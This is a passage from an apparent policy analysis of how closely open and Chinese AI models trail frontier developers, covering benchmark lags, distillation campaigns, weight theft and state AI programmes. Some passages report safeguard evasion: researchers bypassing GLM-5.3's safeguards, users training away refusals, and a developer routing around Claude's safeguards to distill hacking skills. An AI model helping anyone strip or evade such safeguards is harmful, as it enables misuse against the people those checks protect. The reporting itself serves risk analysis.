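Followers also seem to need much less compute than the leaders did. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier, with about an eleventh of the training compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, they would explain only a 1.7-fold reduction over that period. Moonshot may have made up the rest by learning from stronger models' outputs or by tuning its model to the tests. The comparison itself may also be wrong, since Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative.

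### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap between models can be much smaller on tests whose questions developers can see. On a public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74 percent of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79 percent. On a private test that CAISI wrote in the same field, they scored 44 and 60 percent. Tuning to the public test would explain the larger gap on the private one, although the private test also involves a different kind of work, translating whole programs from one language to another. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked those on which DeepSeek did badly.

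Some public tests have also become too easy to separate strong models. On three sets of competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent. An average over many such tests will make a follower look close even if it would fail at harder problems.

The choice of tasks can change the trend. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index in a straight line and found that it would reach zero on December 3. Raschka happened to measure the lag on that date and found the best open model 93 days behind. Much of the improvement on the main index came from coding, and when Dborin looked at 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed at just under five months.

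The lag also depends on the day it is measured. A published model stays the same while the leaders improve, so its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and its successor followed about 100 days later. If no other open model had overtaken it by then, its lag would have risen to about 195 days and averaged about 145, or nearly five months. This explains part of the difference between Raschka's figures, measured mainly on release dates, and Epoch AI's average over every day.

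All of these estimates compare released models, but the leaders often have better models that they haven't released. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, but the public only got a model of about that strength, Fable 5, in June. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on Raschka's index in December, almost six months after Fable 5's release but more than nine months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. The estimates should be corrected by less than that difference, because followers also finish their models some time before releasing them. scaling01 guesses that American developers' longer safety tests could add about a month to the gap with China.

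A shorter lag in months may not mean a smaller gap in capability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new type. They took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper counts as the first reliable agent. But the leading developers had gone from releasing a new model every 120 days to releasing one every 51, so the lag measured in releases grew from about two to almost three.

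### Kimi K3, from level to eight months behind

Kimi K3 set off the year's biggest argument about the lag. Moonshot announced the model on July 16, 2026, with results on 35 benchmarks. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, though Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 trailed Sol and Fable 5 overall. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, 24 covered images and agent tasks, and none covered hacking, biology or very long documents.

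scaling01 applied one method to two indexes and got very different answers. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 scored above Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days old. That put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch AI's index, its preliminary score fell between those of two OpenAI models released in February and March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. scaling01 trusts the second result more, because Epoch AI's index takes account of how difficult each test is. More than half the weight of Artificial Analysis's index goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, so it may be a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

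In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, measuring how far it could get toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the average for the leading American models at 76 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

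In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times out of ten for the two most reliable closed models in earlier tests. Its one success suggests that it could probably break into a small, poorly defended network if someone gave it initial access. The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so refusals explain little of the difference. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

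It is unclear why Kimi K3 is so good at coding but so much worse at hacking, which uses many of the same skills. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Another theory is that Kimi K3 learned partly from the answers of Fable 5, which refuses most hacking tasks. In that case the weakness would be specific to hacking and would be little evidence about Kimi K3's ability to do AI research.

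The table shows how far apart the judgements were.

| Judgement of Kimi K3 | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Mainly users' votes between pairs of answers | 0 |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis's main index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis's index for comparisons over time | 3.1 |
| scaling01 | Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Benchmarks and users' reports | At least 4, probably 6 |
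| Ryan Greenblatt | Estimated quality of pre-training | About 8 |

Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* also quotes Greenblatt's estimate, and notes that Moonshot ran Kimi K3 at maximum effort on every test, which usually meant letting it write far more than its rivals did. Practical experience also counts against the shortest estimates. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it, even though Kimi K3 may outscore it on their own tests. A lag of five or six months seems the best overall estimate, with a shorter lag for routine coding and a longer one for difficult, open-ended work.

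A follower's current lag may differ from the time it will take to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models on Epoch AI's index and expected them to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone pointed to late December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index in early November, about seven months after the Mythos Preview announcement. Fable 5 is about as strong as Mythos Preview, so the forecast now looks too slow, although the two indexes are not directly comparable.

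By Raschka's figures, Moonshot belongs with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the group within about three months of the lead. But its Kimi K3.1 Pro did much worse when Artificial Analysis switched to mostly private questions, and there is no comparable estimate of its lag on private tests. For now, it seems safer to leave Moonshot in the wider group, within about seven months of the lead.

### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

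Followers can rely on open models only as long as somebody publishes them. A developer gives away more with each release as its models get better at AI research. This matters most to a developer that is ahead, since one that is several months behind reveals little that the leaders lack, though it still helps other followers.

Pressure to earn money may lead some developers to stop releasing their models' weights. Z.ai went public in January 2026, and by July investors valued it at $65 billion, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. Moonshot reportedly told investors in July that it planned to go public within six months. Shareholders will expect sales to grow, but when a model's weights are open, other companies can often host it and keep much of the income. One such host, Fireworks, now processes 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for software developers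 did at the end of March.

Some companies already withhold the weights of their newer models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through their makers' services, though both companies had published the weights of earlier models. But Amazon published Ergo in December, and Mozilla reports that a major American developer returned to open weights over the summer.

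Security rules could end open releases more abruptly. AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often train away its refusals. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as writing that open models "potentially present a higher risk", though he wants safety tests for all powerful models.

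Defenders of open weights answer that the same models help stop attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. One critic replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a criminal group can. Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban would have had limited effect because the strongest open models come from China, and only the Chinese government could stop their release.

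Competition gives followers a reason to keep publishing their model weights. A developer without the best model can still attract customers who want a cheap one that they can adapt, run on their own servers and keep indefinitely. At list prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If open models stay good enough for most work, the leaders will have to cut their prices, leaving them less money for research. That would benefit a rival funded by other sources, such as a cloud computing business or a government.

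Governments may also want open models made in their own countries, so that domestic companies don't have to depend on foreign models. If the US government paid for strong American open models, the funding could keep a developer such as Amazon near the frontier. It would also give every follower, including Chinese ones, better models to download.

The most likely outcome after transformative AI is probably that developers publish older or smaller models and keep their best ones for themselves. Open models would then trail the leader by the developer's own lag plus the time it waits before publishing. If Moonshot were four months behind the leader and held each model back for six, outsiders using its models would be ten months behind. At the current doubling time for task length, the delay would widen the gap in task length from a factor of 2.2 to almost 7. Moonshot would still be as close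 to the lead as before, so the number of frontier competitors would not fall, but a newcomer that depended on its published models would have much less chance of joining them.

In theory, complete openness could end racing, because nobody gains a lead from a discovery that everyone else receives at once. But today's open releases come months after the leaders reach the same level, and the data and most of the methods remain secret.

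## Distillation, staff moves and theft

A developer that is behind can get some of what published weights leave out by training on a rival's answers, hiring its researchers, reading their papers, studying its products or stealing its files. These channels have helped keep leads in AI short, and automated research would affect each one differently.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weak model (the student) to reproduce the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. In the original form of distillation, which dates from 2015, the student learns to match all of those probabilities. If the teacher gives a token the probability *p* and the student gives it *q*, training makes this sum as small as possible:

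−Σ p × log q

The sum covers every token the teacher might have written, so the student also learns from the ones it nearly chose. Customers who rent a model usually see only the text, which shows them the chosen token and nothing about the others. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, prefers to call this training on synthetic data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

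A student model can learn far more from a teacher model's worked reasoning than from its final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with a small open model on school mathematics problems. The model solved under 1 percent of them before training, 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on worked reasoning from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. Because it started so low, part of the gain may come from learning to write out the steps. On harder problems the reasoning helped much less, raising the score from 11 percent to between 12 and 16. Developers now often hide or summarise their models' reasoning, but the paper found that a student still learns something from a summary.

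Copying a model's abilities costs less than developing them because the original developer has already paid for the experiments that failed. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or four billion tokens, to pass on the abilities of its reasoning model R1 to smaller models. Narrow skills evidently survive copying better than broad knowledge. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97, and 62 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72. The smallest student scored 84 percent in mathematics but only 34 percent in science.

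A developer that only copies cannot take the lead, because it has nothing to copy until the leader's model is available. Anthropic's staff had a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview more than three months before the public did. A follower that then spent three months training a model from scratch would be more than six months behind. It could save some of that time by using the copied answers to further train a model it already had.

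A model trained on another model's outputs sometimes surpasses it. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of this to Anthropic training Sonnet on Opus's outputs. But the leader keeps improving too, so a follower needs better methods of its own, or more compute, to overtake it.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

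The alleged scale then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave much higher figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table shows the five for which it published totals, with daily averages because the periods differ.

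| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals overstate the amount of new training data. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already extracted. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as coming from its Kimi models, and saved at least some of them for training.

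OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on September 30. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports that OpenAI alleged 4,000 accounts had made 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot.

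China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims as "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026) that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to hold China back (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Three months later, Anthropic accused seven developers, including SenseTime.

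Tian is right that the practice is common, and Western developers learn from Chinese models too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model. This was legal because Kimi K2.5 is open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train rival models on their outputs.

### How much of the catching up distillation explains

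Anthropic argued in February that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Three US security agencies went further in September, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement" in a joint advisory quoted by CyberScoop. The White House had taken a more modest view in April, conceding in a memo that distilled copies do not have the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

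Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. In February he judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could noticeably improve a model, since a comparable dataset used for Olmo 3 had only 20 billion tokens. But he considers copied answers only a start, because the best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. A rival's attempts cannot replace the model's own, which take most of the compute to generate.

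After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today* that distillation was becoming less important as developers did more reinforcement learning. He thought Claude Fable 5 had probably not influenced Kimi K3 at all, because Fable 5 came out too late. This timing also counts against the theory that Kimi K3 is bad at hacking because it learned from Fable 5's refusals. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls distillation's effect oversold and expects Chinese developers could manage without it.

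Lambert's February argument rested partly on small volumes, which have since grown. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the low end of his estimate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 trillion tokens. His point about reinforcement learning still holds at that volume.

Ho's view lies between the two. He asks whether followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs (distillation). Leaders can invent and copy too, probably with better-paid researchers and certainly with more compute for experiments, so only distillation clearly favours followers. He guesses that it reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold, and he calls the evidence patchy. Olmo 3, for example, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training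 tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

That range fits the comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5, where a roughly sixfold saving in compute remains unexplained after accounting for better algorithms. Distillation could explain much of that saving, though the comparison is shaky.

If better algorithms keep cutting compute needs about threefold a year, a follower that lost a threefold compute saving from distillation and could not get more chips would need about a year to make up for it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a much milder "temporary setback", worst for independent developers, which lack the data that a company like Xiaomi collects from its devices. If Lambert is right that copied answers mainly help at the start of the process, the delay would be much shorter than a year.

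ByteDance offers a rough comparison. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is not among the seven developers Anthropic accused. Ho guesses that its Doubao Pro model performs poorly for the compute that went into it, as expected if distillation saves compute. But he thinks the same of xAI's Grok 3 and 4, so ByteDance's policy may not be the reason.

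The companies hold most of the data that could settle the dispute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which studies how test scores relate to training compute, could not establish how much synthetic data went into recent frontier models. A direct test would be to train the same model twice with equal compute, once with a rival's outputs and once without, and compare the results on private questions. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, and it would help if the company published the size of those gains.

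Anthropic's new safeguards may also have created a natural experiment on how much distillation matters. EconoTimes reports that, according to the company's early results in October, the safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is as important as the security agencies believe, the next models from the accused developers should fall further behind, while ByteDance's should not. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in early November, was probably too far along in development to show an effect. If the lag doesn't grow, that would support Lambert's view, unless the distillers had found another model to distill.

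### People, papers and products

Researchers who change employers bring what they know, including which ideas failed. They can also start a frontier competitor, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. California, where most leading American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a rival.

Staff moves probably help the leaders at least as much as they help followers. Ho puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After he adjusts for living costs, the leaders still pay about twice as much. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, though some people do leave the leaders for smaller developers, such as France's Mistral.

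Published papers also help all developers. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind almost all language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. DeepSeek has published techniques for reducing memory use and for reinforcement learning, and the big American developers still follow the research literature.

Rivals can learn a lot from a product even without a paper, because the product proves that something is possible. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs. Within seven months a small academic team, knowing only the broad design, had built a similar system that scored 80 on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90. OpenAI showed the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used perhaps a tenth of the compute. Ho has heard, but only by word of mouth, that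 Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. According to Cloutier and colleagues, with each new type of model, rivals work out what the leader did and then close the gap.

Knowledge can therefore spread in weeks, but a follower still needs months to make the method work in its own system and train a new model.

### Theft of weights and methods

Anthropic's and OpenAI's accusations are about copied outputs, but stolen weights would give a follower the whole model with no training and no loss of quality. Weaker models have already leaked. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. The following year an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model.

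The files are large but can still be moved. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about six hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take almost a month, and its security staff would have a much better chance of noticing.

Code and research notes are far smaller and easier to steal. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stolen methods would let a follower skip many of the experiments that use most of a developer's research compute, but the follower would still need its own data and about three months for the training run.

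### When AI does most of the research

Automated research could make each channel slower or faster, depending on what the leaders do with it.

| Channel | What would lengthen the lag | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Leaders keep their best models internal | One leader sells a strong model with weak safeguards |
| Staff moves | Fewer people understand the methods, and leaders pay them to stay | A departing insider takes the records of a whole research programme |
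| Papers | Leaders publish less | Automated researchers test each new paper within days |
| Products | Leaders release less, and later | Automated researchers try many explanations at once |
| Theft | Leaders guard weights and code better | A stolen model can do the thief's research |

Keeping models internal is the easiest change for leaders to make, and it seems to work against distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. If a leader held each model back for a year instead of three months, a follower that only copied would be about 15 months behind instead of six. At the current growth rate in METR's measure of task length, the leader's models could then complete tasks about 18 times as long as the follower's could, instead of about 3 times.

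Followers would also lose help with their research. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training environments and study new model designs, and that SenseTime used it to run part of its training. The more research a public model can do, the more a follower gains from access to it, even if the follower never trains on the model's answers.

This defence is only as good as the least careful leader's. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. With three leading developers, a follower can keep learning as long as one of them sells a model close to its best. If only one leader were left, it could block distillation by itself.

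Training time would also matter more. Three months of training puts a follower behind by a factor of 1.8 in task length at the current pace, but would put it behind by a factor of eight if capability doubled every month. At that pace, even a follower that learned the leader's methods on the day of their discovery would be far behind by the time it had trained a model that used them.

Theft is the only one of these channels that could end a lag immediately. A thief that steals a model capable of AI research can use as many copies of it as its chips can run to do that research. If the model were as large as Kimi K3, 100,000 Nvidia H200s could run about 5,000 copies, each working on many tasks at once. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, the follower starts about five weeks behind and later has a capability of 5 when the leader has 10. If the follower stole the leader's weights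 at that moment, it would have 10 as well.

After the theft, the lag would stay at zero only if the thief could improve as fast as the leader. If the thief had so little compute that it improved at half the speed, the leader would reach 100 in 4.7 weeks and the thief in 9.4, so the thief would be almost five weeks behind again. Theft would therefore help a rival with plenty of chips much more than a newcomer with a few thousand.

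## State programmes as new competitors

Anyone who steals an AI model and has plenty of chips is more likely to be a government than a start-up. Governments also have reasons to pay for AI that investors do not share. A state might therefore enter the field, or keep a national developer in it, long after a company would have given up.

### What a state gets for its money

A company stays at the frontier if its profit before training costs, π, covers F, the yearly cost of keeping up. A state can add B, the amount it would pay each year for security and independence, so its developer stays in if

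π + B ≥ F

If a national developer earns $2 billion a year and staying at the frontier costs $20 billion a year, the state would have to value its place there at $18 billion a year or more. That would be a huge sum for a medium-sized country. France spends roughly €6 billion a year on its nuclear weapons. The United States or China could fund it from their defence budgets.

Part of B is independence. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that European leaders worry foreign governments could "weaponize" the technology Europe buys from abroad. The EU depends on other countries for over 80 percent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to its Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. But a state can get most of this independence from a good year-old model, as long as the model runs on computers the state controls.

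The other part is survival, and an old model doesn't help with that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that a superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence without gaps. Some experts doubt that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures, but a state may not want to rely on that. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side can easily overestimate the other. If one speeds up to feel safer, the other feels less safe and speeds up too, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma.

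Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. If they are right, B could stay low for years and then rise sharply at about the time AI starts to do most AI research, when a newcomer would have the least time to catch up.

A frightened state could also try to stop the leader, through cyberattacks or by bombing its data centres, instead of competing with it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over an AI programme that looks harmless, but easier if the rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion. Such attacks would delay the leader and might remove it, so a state's fear could reduce the number of competitors as well as increase it.

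### China's companies and the state behind them

China's strongest developers are companies, and the state mostly helps them indirectly. It set up a $48 billion fund for the chip industry in 2024 and an $8 billion fund for AI in 2025, and local governments offer cheap electricity and computing. The state also defends the companies abroad. For example, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) responded to distillation accusations against Moonshot in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

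Beijing's main AI plan, from August 2025, aims to put AI into factories, hospitals and offices. This fits the view of Rendall and colleagues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot have both said that they want to build AGI, and they can try to do so without a state order.

Access to chips limits state programmes most. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 7, 2022. It has loosened and tightened the rules several times since, and in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. Chinese developers have also rented American chips in other countries. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes how the restrictions pushed Chinese companies toward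 open models built on "good enough" technology. One specialist interviewed in the article thinks the restrictions made these companies more creative and efficient.

Domestic production covers part of the shortfall. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best AI chips, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each is worth about 0.8 of an Nvidia H100 on paper, so the year's output would equal 480,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute. If Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba split all of Huawei's output equally, each would receive 7 percent of what OpenAI had. They own other chips too, so their real position is better. Still, the controls seem to have made the frontier more expensive for Chinese developers without keeping them from reaching it. The controls would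 matter more once the number of chips determines how many automated researchers a developer can run.

### Beijing's own export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own, on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a state newspaper, explains that the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Other technologies would need a licence. According to 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, a model's core technology falls in this second group if the model meets any one of these conditions:

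- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train;
- it has at least two trillion parameters; or
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the size limit, but the draft exempts technology that is already public, which covers the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need permission to install it on a foreign customer's servers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the controls do not cover access through programming interfaces, so Baidu could still sell the model's answers from China.

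The draft rules would do more to keep Chinese competitors under Chinese control than to slow any of the competitors down. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion or more. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus became independent again. The new rules would give officials a standing list of technologies to check such sales against. They would also make publishing the weights the simplest way to get a large Chinese model onto foreign servers, and published weights help followers everywhere. While the draft is pending, developers must register exports of the listed technologies. 上游新闻, a Chinese news site, reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so.

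### One Chinese competitor or several

For now, China adds several competitors. In December 2025 CAISI found a growing number of Chinese companies at the country's own frontier, and by late 2026 three or four were within about seven months of the world's best. They compete with one another for customers and investors, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both want to sell shares to the public. Moonshot has reason to hurry because of domestic rivals such as Z.ai as well as foreign ones such as Anthropic.

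Beijing could change this faster than Washington could merge American developers. It has great influence over who gets domestic chips, electricity and permission to go public, and no court is likely to stop it. In the example above, pooling Huawei's output would turn four developers, each with 7 percent of OpenAI's compute, into one with 28 percent. There would be three fewer competitors, but the remaining one would be much more dangerous to the leader. Beijing would probably do this only if it came to see superintelligence as a matter of survival.

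### Europe: a lot of chips, late

The EU's largest programme is a plan for seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that private consortia will build and governments will partly fund. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, so at least 600,000 in all. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so 600,000 of them would match about 1.5 million H100s, nearly as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. They would need a little over a gigawatt of power. OpenAI added about that much in 2025 alone, going by SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026).

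But the EU's chips would arrive years later. The sites should start work within 18 months of selection in early 2027, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body. That means the second half of 2028 if nothing slips, but in November the organisers had to move the deadline for one of the two groups of bids to February 2027 because governments needed more time to approve the money.

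The headline figure for Europe's AI gigafactories is €30 billion, of which €10 billion would be public. Open Future counts only about €1 billion ($1.14 billion) of EU money as firm, with member states expected to match it. The rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which the member states have not agreed on. For comparison, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month in rent, according to the filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that the chips will still be American, so a change in US export policy could stop the whole plan.

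EuroHPC JU intends the gigafactories to be shared by researchers, public bodies and companies across Europe, particularly small firms, rather than used by a single competitor. The tender mentions frontier training, but a developer that wanted to use all 600,000 chips for one model would have to persuade seven consortia and thousands of other customers to wait.

A separate EU competition is closer to a frontier project, at least in its goals. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) says the aim is to build models that outperform the best in the world. The winner, a group called EUROPA led by the Italian company Domyn, will train an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) says the model must have more than 400 billion parameters and calls this the scale of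 the world's most advanced systems, though Kimi K3 has seven times as many. EUROPA will reportedly have its own cluster of 6,000 Blackwell chips (FoxxeLabs' *Europe's EUROPA Consortium Wins €300M Frontier AI Challenge with Multilingual Foundation Model*), or about 1 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2025. It looks likely to produce a useful model for Europe's smaller languages but very unlikely to reach superintelligence first.

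Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is spending €125 million on a contest to create at least three European frontier labs, starting with ten teams that get two years of support. Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI* describes the plan as leapfrogging to the next frontier instead of entering the current race between language models. The plan depends on a better method existing and a small team being able to find it. The budget is tiny, but if a team succeeded, a count of competitors based on compute would miss it.

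### Mistral

France's Mistral is the European developer with the best chance of getting near the frontier. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of over €21 billion. Samsung led the round, with the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leader (Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Luxembourg and a French state investment bank also took part, so Mistral is a private company with several governments among its backers.

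Anthropic's payments to SpaceX would use up €3 billion in less than three months. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in March to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips. If each chip provides as much compute as 2.5 H100s, the purchase would equal about 2 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

Mistral says the money will expand its frontier research. But its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, argues that customers used to ask who could build the most powerful model and now ask how to use AI without giving up control. Mistral would probably not put it that way if it expected to build the most powerful model. It can do well by supplying models that European banks and ministries run themselves, and its government investors may be content with that.

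### The Gulf, Asia and Switzerland

The Gulf states have money and energy, but the US government decides how many chips they get. In November 2025 it allowed G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. The Emirates is building a campus planned for five gigawatts, with OpenAI as a partner in the first gigawatt. Both the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have developed models, though most of the planned capacity would serve foreign customers. A data centre in Abu Dhabi that runs OpenAI's models strengthens OpenAI rather than adding a competitor.

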